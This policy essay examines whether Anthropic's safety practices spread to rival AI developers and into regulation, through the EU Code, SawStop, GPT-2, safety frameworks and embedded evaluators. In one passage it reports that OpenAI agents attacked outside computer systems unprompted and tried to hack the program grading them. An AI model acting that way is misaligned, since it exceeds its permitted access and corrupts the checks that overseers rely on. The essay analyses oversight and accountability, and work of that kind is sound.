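The European Union relies on a more flexible test. Its AI Act imposes duties on the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary code gives them a way to show that they comply. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines *best practice* as what these developers accept at a given time as the best way to assess and reduce serious risks. It defines *state of the art* as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".

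A developer can't create a best practice alone under this definition, because other developers have to accept the practice. But it can advance the state of the art without their agreement.

Advancing the state of the art affects some duties more than others. Signatories promise to adopt a state-of-the-art safety framework and to use methods that are at least state of the art for testing models and for modelling and estimating risks. The wording is weaker for the safeguards themselves, which must be "appropriate" and robust enough against jailbreaks and similar attacks. Filtering a model's inputs and outputs is only one of eight examples of such measures.

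The Code's preamble partly closes this gap. In it, signatories accept that a measure will "often" have to match or exceed the state of the art to count as appropriate, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. That exception is hard to meet, but the word "often" still lets a company argue that its case is different.

Suppose one developer publishes a better classifier and a better way of attacking classifiers. The Code does not require a rival to install the classifier, but the rival must use state-of-the-art techniques to check how well its own safeguards work, so it may have to try the new attack on them. If they fail and the remaining risk is unacceptable, it must strengthen them, restrict the model or keep it off the market. It must also be ready to explain its choice of method to the EU's AI Office. The first developer's work can therefore force a rival to look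 for weaknesses, but the rival still chooses how to respond. Samwald and colleagues also want regulators and companies to recognise alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently.

Another provision of the Code's security commitment removes a developer's duty to protect a model from theft if at least one openly downloadable model is more capable. This makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one. But it also means that a single open release can remove the duty for every less capable model, whoever developed it.

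The Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the main Chinese developers were not on the list. Companies that don't sign must show in other ways that they comply with the Act, and following the Code does not conclusively prove that a signatory complies.

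When the Code appeared, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the Code might shape expectations worldwide as a minimum standard of practice. Its direct legal effect is narrower. A court outside Europe could treat the Code as evidence of what careful developers do, but the Code does not oblige it to.

### When the adopter looks like an exception

A regulator may accept that one firm has succeeded and still doubt that everyone can follow. Honda's CVCC engine is an example. In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by about 90% within roughly five years, and American manufacturers protested that they could not do it in time. Honda's engine ignited a small pocket of fuel-rich mixture and used the flame to burn a leaner mixture in the main chamber. In late 1972 the engine met the 1975 limits in government tests without a catalytic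 converter.

Manufacturers could still object that a design for a small Honda might not suit a large American car. Honda answered by adapting a Chevrolet Impala, which also met the 1975 limits. By then the Environmental Protection Agency had given the industry another year to meet them, and Congress later allowed further delays. Honda had weakened its rivals' technical objection, but regulators also had to consider how quickly the largest manufacturers could change what they built.

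Smaller firms and open-weight developers could object to Anthropic's classifiers in much the same way. The most convincing reply would be a successful trial of the classifiers on those developers' own kind of product, as with the Impala.

### The fear of setting a standard

*The T. J. Hooper* gives firms a reason to prefer that nobody adopts a safeguard, because a single adopter can make its competitors look careless. SawStop accused the saw industry of acting on this reasoning.

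Judge Agee set out SawStop's allegations in *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker Inc.* (2015). SawStop began offering to license its brake to manufacturers in 2000, at a royalty of about 8% of wholesale prices, and several showed interest. According to SawStop, manufacturers met during their trade association's annual meeting in October 2001 and agreed that either all of them would adopt the brake or none would. They allegedly chose none so that they could keep telling juries that the technology was not viable. A few months later, Ryobi dropped a licensing deal that was nearly concluded. SawStop could not license the brake and began selling its own saws in 2004.

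Those are SawStop's claims, which the judges had to assume were true at that stage. The judges let the boycott claim proceed but threw out related claims about how safety standards were set. The manufacturers had other reasons to hesitate. The brake was untested in the market, it did nothing about wood thrown back at the user, and one industry insider feared that people would stop using their other guards. No court decided whether the alleged agreement existed. According to Justia's *SD3 II, LLC v. Black & Decker* (2018), the appeal judges ended the case because SawStop had sued too late.

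A firm can have a similar worry about its own products without conspiring with anyone. In CPSC's *Historic Table Saw Rule Could Provide Greatest Net Benefits of Any Rule* (2023), a member of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) argued that manufacturers seemed afraid to sell safer saws because injured users of their other saws might then sue. That is one official's reading of their motives, but the incentive is real. An AI developer that protects its best model with a filter can be asked why an older model, or a platform for contractors, doesn't have the same one.

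The incentive could also lead a company to adopt a safeguard quietly, or to say little about how low its cost was, to avoid creating evidence against itself. Anthropic has instead published its computing costs and called on others to adopt similar measures. That makes its example more useful in court, including to anyone who sues Anthropic over a gap in what its own safeguards cover.

### What became of the saw rule

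SawStop's inventors also sought regulation, petitioning the CPSC in April 2003 to require protection on all table saws. The commission opened a rulemaking in 2011 and in 2017 proposed a rule that set a performance test without naming a technology. A saw would pass if it cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres into a probe representing a finger as the probe approached the spinning blade at one metre per second.

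In a revised proposal in November 2023, the commission estimated that the rule would prevent or lessen 49,176 injuries a year and bring net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. The industry's voluntary standard had required better blade guards since 2010, but the commission's data suggested that injuries had not fallen.

SawStop's patents worked against its technology becoming expected practice. When SawStop sued another manufacturer in 2024, two commissioners, Feldman and Dziak (2024), accused it in *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* of intending to act as a "gatekeeper". They noted that commission staff had identified the defendant's technology as a potential competitor to SawStop's. Bills in California and Illinois had already stalled. Opponents there warned of a SawStop monopoly and higher prices, according to ENR's *Trump Administration Drops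 Planned Consumer Table Saw Safety Rule*. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission also called for dropping the federal proposal, which it described as a requirement to use one company's patented technology, according to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*.

That description overstated the rule, which would have allowed any device that passed the test. Two of SawStop's patents had also expired by 2023. But competitors had reason to worry that the remaining patents would make it hard to pass the test without a licence.

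CPSC (2025) announced in August 2025 that it would drop the table-saw rule and several others, saying that they no longer matched its priorities and did not advance safety. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) made the withdrawal formal on 29 September. To adopt such a rule later, the commission will have to issue a new proposal.

More than 22 years after the petition, no federal rule required the brake, even though a jury had held one manufacturer liable for leaving it out and a regulator had estimated its benefits at more than a billion dollars a year. This is strong evidence against assuming that one firm's working safeguard will become mandatory in time. AI companies replace their models within months, so even a much faster process could finish too late to address the danger that prompted it.

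The brake's main champion stood to profit from licences and from a rule that would burden its competitors, and the resulting suspicion was a handicap. An AI developer can reduce such suspicion by publishing its methods, licensing any patents freely, and supporting rules that let rivals reach the same result in their own way. It can't remove the suspicion entirely, because a company that already meets a standard gains an advantage when the standard becomes law.

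### Has this happened to an AI developer?

It is unclear whether any court or regulator has yet used one AI developer's safeguard as a reason to fault another. The Commission's page on the Code lists the signatories and reports no findings against any of them, but that is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Signatories send their full safety reports to the AI Office under confidentiality rules and publish at most a summary, so an official could tell a company that a competitor's filter works better without the public hearing of it. Lawsuits also often settle before a judge writes an opinion.

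For catastrophic misuse, such a comparison is more promising in the EU than in an American court, because the AI Office can question a developer's safeguards before anyone is hurt. Negligence and product liability are better suited to frequent harms to identifiable people, such as dangerous medical advice from a chatbot. The injured user has usually used one company's product, which makes it harder for that company to argue that a rival's model would have done the same damage.

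## Do rivals follow?

Companies sometimes copy each other within weeks, much faster than courts and regulators act. If being known for a safeguard helps one developer hire better engineers or win bigger contracts, its rivals have a commercial reason to adopt the safeguard too. Anthropic has counted on this incentive from the start. It is hard to tell how well it works, because developers also face the same new dangers, governments and bad news, and might have acted alike anyway.

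### How a practice could spread

Researchers who worry about AI may prefer an employer that takes precautions. Business customers may want a supplier that won't embarrass them, and journalists may write about whoever acted first. The first developer's published methods make the safeguard easier to copy. As more companies adopt it, those without it stand out more, until they have to explain why they lack it. xAI was in that position in July 2025, when it released Grok 4 without a safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI, which published a report the next month.

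Whether rivals follow can depend on how much a safeguard costs to copy. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a safeguard costs each company $10 million a year, and that each company without it loses $4 million a year in recruits and customers to every company that has it. The others each lose $4 million when one company adopts the safeguard and $8 million when two do, so nobody follows until three companies have adopted it. If the first company publishes its methods and this cuts the cost to $3 million, the $4 million loss is enough to make all the others follow.

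Real companies differ in how much pressure they need before they follow. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that such differences can make the outcome very sensitive to small changes. Suppose a pioneer has four rivals, and the first will adopt a safeguard after seeing one other company do so, the second after seeing two, the third after three and the fourth after four. All five companies end up adopting it. But if the most willing rival needs to see two adopters instead of one, nobody follows the pioneer. Universal adoption may therefore have needed a lot of luck, and an example that nobody followed may have come close to working.

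In November 2026 Amodei described how recruiting adds to the pressure on rivals. He wrote that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic had recruited joined because they knew the company for some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in X. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, he adds, and Anthropic can influence rivals this way without being the leading company, though less strongly.

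This account comes from one man with a stake in the strategy, and he names no practice, company or date. A company that becomes interested in a safeguard may not adopt it. The candidates also deliver this message at their new employer's request, so a rival can't easily tell how many would have chosen Anthropic anyway for the pay or the work. Still, the account is plausible, because good AI researchers are scarce and a company that loses several of them over the same complaint has reason to listen. If he is right, rivals should be quicker to copy practices that recruits care about than ones they never hear of, such as limits on how fast data can leave a server.

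### GPT-2, an example that rivals did not follow

OpenAI tried to set an example of caution when it announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019. It held back the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training), because people might use it to mass-produce fake news or spam. It then released larger versions in stages, hoping to start a discussion about when developers should publish their models.

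Other developers released similar models before OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2. In August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. In September the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model, CTRL, in full. OpenAI released the full model in November and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

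That July, while the staged release was under way, Askell, Brundage and Jack Clark had set out what makes rival developers likely to cooperate, in OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019). Cooperation is likelier if developers:

- trust their rivals to reciprocate;
- share the benefits of safe development;
- lose little if a rival defects;
- gain little by defecting themselves;
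- all suffer when something goes wrong.

GPT-2 met few of these conditions. Anyone with enough computing power could win attention by publishing a copy, and the harm was speculative. Academic custom also favoured openness, so the burden was on OpenAI to justify withholding the model.

Leading American developers later kept the weights of most of their best models private, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 in 2020. But private weights also let a company charge for access, so this is weak evidence that rivals had adopted OpenAI's caution over GPT-2.

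### Safety frameworks

Safety frameworks spread much further. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. By October 2025 thirteen organisations had published a framework.

Anthropic counts its influence on rivals as a success for the race to the top. In its own assessment from February 2026, it wrote that its policy had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months, though Google DeepMind took eight. The frameworks are similar in that all three companies named dangerous capabilities in advance and tied safeguards to them. The companies could have promised caution in other ways, such as reserving a fixed share of their computing for safety research, so the shared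 design is some evidence of copying.

But the companies had other reasons to act, and could have found the design elsewhere. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, was promoting the idea to developers in 2023. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park that November, and OpenAI announced the week before the summit that it was working on a framework. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. Google DeepMind released its framework four days before that promise became public. Most of the later frameworks came from companies that had made the promise.

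Anthropic may have influenced its rivals indirectly, by giving officials the idea that they then pressed on other companies. The British government recommended "responsible capability scaling" in its guidance for Bletchley, about five weeks after Anthropic had published a policy with nearly the same name. Anthropic probably influenced the design of the frameworks and may have led OpenAI to publish sooner. For most of the companies that came later, the promise at Seoul better explains why they published anything.

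Publishing a framework is also much easier than keeping to it. *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (NPR, July 2026) covered an outside review, which found that the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. Five months earlier, Anthropic had turned some of its promises into recommendations. If a prominent company's example can raise standards, it can presumably also lower them, though the timing alone does not show that this happened.

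Anthropic says it had hoped to apply safeguards itself when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, then use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to do the same. However, it found the thresholds much harder to judge than it expected. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, though the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

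Rivals adopted policies similar to Anthropic's, but Anthropic could not give them strong evidence that the danger had arrived. It concluded that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

### Safeguards against biological weapons

In the same assessment, Anthropic wrote that some companies had adopted classifiers "in a similar vein" to its ASL-3 defences against biological weapons. It did not name them. The companies' own documents show when four of its main rivals acted:

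- **OpenAI** described a monitor that blocked dangerous biology answers in its April 2025 report on the models o3 and o4-mini, about five weeks before Anthropic activated ASL-3. In July it applied a fuller set of biological safeguards to ChatGPT Agent. Like Anthropic, it did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.
- **Google** reported in August 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that it was taking extra precautions.
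- **xAI** described filters for requests about biological and chemical weapons in its August 2025 report on Grok 4.
- **Meta** had listed chemical and biological weapons among the risks in its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. Its Llama models had open weights at the time, which limited what any filter could do.

OpenAI's first monitor and Meta's framework came before Anthropic activated ASL-3, so these dates don't fit a simple account in which rivals copied that decision. A company also needs time to build and test such a system, so Anthropic's announcement in late May is unlikely to explain much of what OpenAI launched in mid-July. Anthropic had published its classifier method at the end of January, which left more time for it to influence OpenAI, but OpenAI may well have been working on its own monitor by then.

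A common cause explains the sequence better. Several companies' models became good at biology within a few months of each other, and the companies had committed in their frameworks to respond to such abilities. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems in laboratory work. xAI had additional reasons, since it had just faced criticism over Grok 4 and had agreed to the safety chapter of the EU's Code. Anthropic may still deserve some indirect credit if its example helped bring about the frameworks of 2023 and 2024, which led to the safeguards of 2025.

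The rivals have not copied Anthropic's strictness. In the July 2026 test by Marshall and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 refused far more of the dangerous biology questions than the leading models from Google, xAI and OpenAI did. The rivals may have decided that such a strict model would turn away too many honest biologists, so the gap does not prove that they were careless. Anthropic itself relaxed its newest model's biology restrictions in August. Google did make Gemini 3.1 Pro much stricter between May and July. It might have been responding to Anthropic's example, but outside testers were comparing the companies' models by then, and a poor score would have embarrassed Google regardless of which company scored best.

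### Nine hours in September

The quickest apparent case of rivals following Anthropic took a single day, Saturday 12 September 2026. The times given here are US Eastern and come from Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. At 10 a.m. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for slower gains in capability. About an hour later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), quoted the essay and wrote "Dario is right". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at 12:30 p.m. that he agreed. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but thought the details needed work.

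All three named Amodei or his essay, so they were clearly responding to him. It is less clear what they would have said without him, because much of the industry had been moving the same way for months.

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Mark Chen, its chief research officer; Shane Legg of Google DeepMind; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist for AI; and Amodei. The employees wanted the option of slowing down but did not ask their own companies to slow down at once, and they noted that competition discourages any company from doing so alone. But some of the most senior researchers at rival companies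 had publicly accepted the main idea two months before their bosses endorsed it. Amodei took his title from the employees' phrase.

Events over the summer had alarmed people across the industry. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to, in what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. The agents had also tried to hack the program that graded them. OpenAI would have known about the incident without reading a competitor's essay. Then, shortly before the leaders' agreement, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning about the technology, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

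Political pressure pushed in the same direction. Congressional elections were 51 days away, and legislators were pressing their leaders to stay in session and act on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety before growth might be the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set.

Some of what looked like a response had also started earlier. On the Friday, the day before the essay appeared, Altman said in an interview that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing a joint body to test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) relayed reporting that traced those talks to an essay by Hassabis in July, so Google led on that proposal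 and Anthropic was one of the companies that followed.

Amodei's essay probably mattered most as a signal that it was safe to speak. In terms of Granovetter's model, the summer's events had reduced the pressure each company needed to speak, and Amodei then moved first. The best evidence that a rival copied him concerns embedded evaluators, which the employees' statement had not mentioned. Amodei committed Anthropic to them, and Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow suit, ABC News reported.

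### What the endorsers had done by December

Agreeing with a competitor on social media takes almost no effort. That night David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Berkowitz quoted him as writing that if they did not, people would know the whole thing was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that suit the companies.

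OpenAI has done the most to act on its endorsement. Within days it backed a bill in the House of Representatives that would make embedded evaluators compulsory, as Rubio-Licht noted. In November it announced a pilot with four outside organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Safety researchers complained that the assessors would get much less than the "employee-like access" Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet and that it expected to deepen the arrangements.

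OpenAI's explanation of the pilot makes it less clear that the company was copying Anthropic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord, a pact between the government and six AI companies, and did not mention Altman's pledge. He saw this as a retreat (Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). However, the accord dates from 29 September, 17 days after Altman made his pledge. Anthropic's example therefore seems to have prompted the pledge, and the accord may have helped turn part of it into action.

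Google's two main steps may prove valuable, but they don't count as following Anthropic because they began before Hassabis endorsed Amodei. In August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to make tests of private models more trustworthy. Plans for the joint testing body also date back to the summer. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

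Musk proposed on 15 September that the leading American companies and several Chinese ones should test each other's models before release. The idea was new and his own, but his company made its firmer commitments jointly with others, through the White House.

In the accord, the six companies endorsed internal controls, a dedicated safety team, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) noted that the companies already did several of these things. On 3 December the White House published deadlines, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Each company is to form its team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of December, and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January. All of this remains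 voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Amodei has noted that the accord advocated steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, instead explained the accord as Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures. The list of signatories supports Basu, because the White House brought in two companies, Meta and Nvidia, that Amodei's essay had not. Neither company's chief executive was among those who endorsed him on 12 September. Basu also reported that OpenAI launched a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent on the day of the signing.

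The essay's central request was for slower progress. Evaluators, auditors and a testing body could make a slowdown easier to verify, but a company can have all three and still develop its models as fast as before. Anthropic later delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. When Anthropic disclosed this at the end of November, OpenAI echoed its call for guardrails (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*), but supporting rules for everyone is much easier than matching the delay.

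### How to tell copying from coincidence

The dates when companies announce safeguards are a poor guide to who influenced whom, because the work starts months earlier. Internal plans and budget requests would be more useful. If OpenAI's engineers asked for money for a biology monitor before Anthropic published its classifier method, Anthropic's paper can't have prompted the request. If they cited the paper in their request, that would be strong evidence of influence. Outsiders rarely see such documents, though lawsuits sometimes make them public. The EU's AI Office can also ask signatories of its Code why they chose a particular method.

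Odd details also help show whether a rival copied a safeguard or developed it independently. A rival that adopts one of Anthropic's arbitrary choices, such as a peculiar threshold or exemption, has probably copied it. If both companies merely filter biology questions, they may have noticed the same danger.

Researchers could also compare safeguards that one company pioneered with similar ones that outside experts recommended but no company pioneered. Suppose that Anthropic is the first to adopt ten measures and its rivals take up six of them within a year, but the rivals also take up four of ten measures in the comparison group. Anthropic's example would then explain about two of the six adoptions. Even that estimate could be too high, because a pioneer tends to choose measures that are already becoming easier to adopt, and its rivals would have found those attractive too. A fair count would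 have to include failures, such as GPT-2's staged release, and cases in which Anthropic followed others.

Amodei's claim about recruits is unusually easy to test for anyone with access to the companies' hiring records. Candidates who turn down an offer often give a reason, so the records would show which companies lost the most people to Anthropic over a given practice. If he is right, those companies should have adopted the practice sooner than competitors that lost few people over it, even though all of them read the same news and dealt with the same governments.

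## Does acting alone produce evidence that regulators use?

Even if no rival copies a safeguard, a legislature can make it compulsory for the whole industry. Legislators are wary of requiring measures that may prove useless or ruinous, and few know how a frontier AI developer works. A company that has already tried a measure can tell them what it involved and what went wrong.

Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that one aim of safety frameworks, which he helped METR to devise in 2023, was to create a testbed for regulation. The argument runs roughly as follows:

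1. Some companies adopt a safeguard voluntarily.
2. Using it shows them which parts work and which need to change.
3. Officials can see that the safeguard is feasible, and companies that already use it have less reason to oppose a law requiring it.
4. The law extends it to companies that would never have volunteered.

A voluntary practice can influence a law even if companies remain free to drop it. Karnofsky hoped that such practices would become a minimum standard for regulation if politicians came to care strongly about AI risk. If they didn't, the practices might be the best anyone could get.

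By 2026 he had narrowed the argument, because he had noticed in policy discussions that officials cared enormously about whether a measure was feasible without unduly slowing the industry. He therefore put less hope in companies agreeing that strict rules would be desirable in theory, and more in companies adopting useful measures that don't slow them down, which laws could later require. The drawback is that this approach mostly produces evidence about measures that don't slow companies down. For example, if no company will delay a model for a year on its own, nobody learns what a year's delay would achieve.

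### What the first laws kept

Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the principles behind voluntary frameworks had helped inform early AI policy. It cited California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice as examples. Under all three, the largest developers are expected to write a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

SB 53, which became law in September 2025, places its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it does in response, how it protects the model's weights and how it uses outside assessors. The policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2023 and 2024 covered most of these topics. The law also requires companies to report serious incidents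 to the state, normally within 15 days, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 lets each company choose its own thresholds and safeguards. It does not require companies to use classifiers, meet a particular level of protection against theft, or hold back models they find dangerous. In its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards were not ready. California's legislature tried something similar in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. An early version of SB 53 included audits from 2030, but legislators removed them before the final vote.

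New York's law also lost its strictest rule. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model if the release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators rewrite it to largely match California's law, and the rewrite removed the ban. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's, and set up an office to oversee developers.

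| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company must write a safety framework | Yes, and publish it | Yes, and publish it | Yes, and send it to the AI Office |
| Who sets the danger thresholds | The company | The company | The company, with reasons |
| Company must hold back a model if the risk is too high | No | No | Yes, by its own criteria |
| Outside assessment | Company describes its approach | Company describes its approach | Required, with exceptions |

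Karnofsky concedes that the most promising regulation mostly consists of telling companies to have such a policy, and that lawmakers have not come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or pauses. This is a fair description of the American laws but a little too pessimistic about the Code, which can oblige a signatory to keep a model off the market. The Code also requires independent outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the company has searched and found no qualified evaluator. Its separate state-of-the-art test can raise the standard further.

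The text of SB 53 is the best evidence that voluntary practice influenced the law. In its findings, the legislature noted that major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. These findings correspond to steps 3 and 4 of the testbed argument. The influence also reached New York, where Hochul said that the state was building on California's framework. It is harder to isolate in Europe, because the AI Act already obliged developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks. The companies' frameworks at most helped the Code's drafters decide what that should involve.

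We can't tell from this how much Anthropic contributed. California's findings name no company, and about a dozen companies had published frameworks by then. In a reply to a critic, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei says that Anthropic "played a key role" in SB 53 when supporting regulation was politically dangerous, and that it argued for a stronger version. Anthropic publicly endorsed the bill shortly before it passed. But lobbying for a bill is different from supplying evidence for it, and a company could lobby without having adopted any safeguard. Having its own framework probably made Anthropic's support more persuasive, since it must have thought that what it was asking for was workable.

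Once a state can fine companies for breaking their voluntary promises, they have a reason to promise less. Anthropic now meets its legal duties partly through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, calls this document weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and says it contains nothing binding about models used only inside the company. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defends it as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, California can enforce the weaker document, but Anthropic's compliance with the more ambitious one is still voluntary.

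### From embedded evaluators to bills in Congress

Anthropic deliberately used the testbed argument for embedded evaluators. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei committed the company to them and called on governments to make other frontier developers do the same. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and how the finished models behave. Amodei compared them to the officials who sometimes work inside banks alongside the staff they supervise.

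METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which METR assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies were using internally. So by September, four leading developers had already given METR some access to their internal work. Amodei's new step was to promise continuous access, close to an employee's.

The White House Accord of 29 September includes an outside check that resembles Amodei's proposal but is looser. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord asks for an independent external "auditor or evaluator" to assess whether a company's controls work, including those meant to stop models from hacking other systems. An auditing firm that visited once a year and read the company's records might satisfy the accord, even if no auditor were based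 at the company.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, gave the first details of the company's own arrangement. A team from METR had begun work with employee-like access and would publish the results of its assessments. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also evaluators. Anthropic said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six METR employees had office space and company equipment, and that Anthropic could require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic could not veto publication.

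Meanwhile, the House bill that OpenAI backed within days of Amodei's essay included embedded evaluators. At the end of November, Amodei listed them among five principles for federal law, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems with little human involvement), and pacing the frontier. By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but none is law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put evaluators inside AI companies, but they would work for the government.

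Altman's September pledge is the clearest case of Anthropic's influence, because he was openly replying to Amodei. For the accord and the bills, only the order of events is known. External audits are an old idea, and California's legislature had tried to require them in 2024. A bill also usually takes more than a few days to write, so the House bill's drafters may have thought of evaluators before Amodei's essay appeared. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators match his proposal more closely than the accord's auditors do, but the act's drafters could have borrowed the idea from banking, as he did, or from nuclear power, where the US regulator has stationed inspectors at plants since the late 1970s.

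The arrangement at Anthropic may prove more useful to legislators for the problems it exposes. The first major results came on 5 November, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

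Anthropic's reason is respectable, since a report that taught rivals how to speed up their research could increase the risk it described. But readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. A law could handle this better than a contract between a company and its evaluator. For example, evaluators could send the complete evidence to a regulator bound by confidentiality, and the regulator rather than the company could decide what the public may see. The drafters of a bill might not have thought of this problem until someone tried the arrangement. A testbed should reveal flaws like this one, but there is no sign yet that any of the bills' drafters have made use of it.

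### Proof that a safeguard works and proof that it is needed

A legislator considering whether to require a safeguard will want to know whether it works and whether the danger is serious enough to justify requiring it. Anthropic's classifiers provide good evidence on the first question, but the company has much less evidence on the second.

Anthropic calls the difficulty a "zone of ambiguity", because its biology tests could not show whether the risk was low or high. Karnofsky explains that this upset the original plan, in which he and others had imagined a single risk threshold that a company would cross early enough to prevent disaster, yet late enough for its warnings to persuade governments. Instead, more than nine months after activating its ASL-3 protections as a precaution, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

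Suppose the best available tests put the yearly chance of a catastrophe from some model between 0.01% and 2%. A careful company will act on the upper figure, but a minister who doesn't want to regulate can quote the lower one, and the company has no evidence to refute it. The company's decision to protect its model shows only that it was worried, which the minister already knew.

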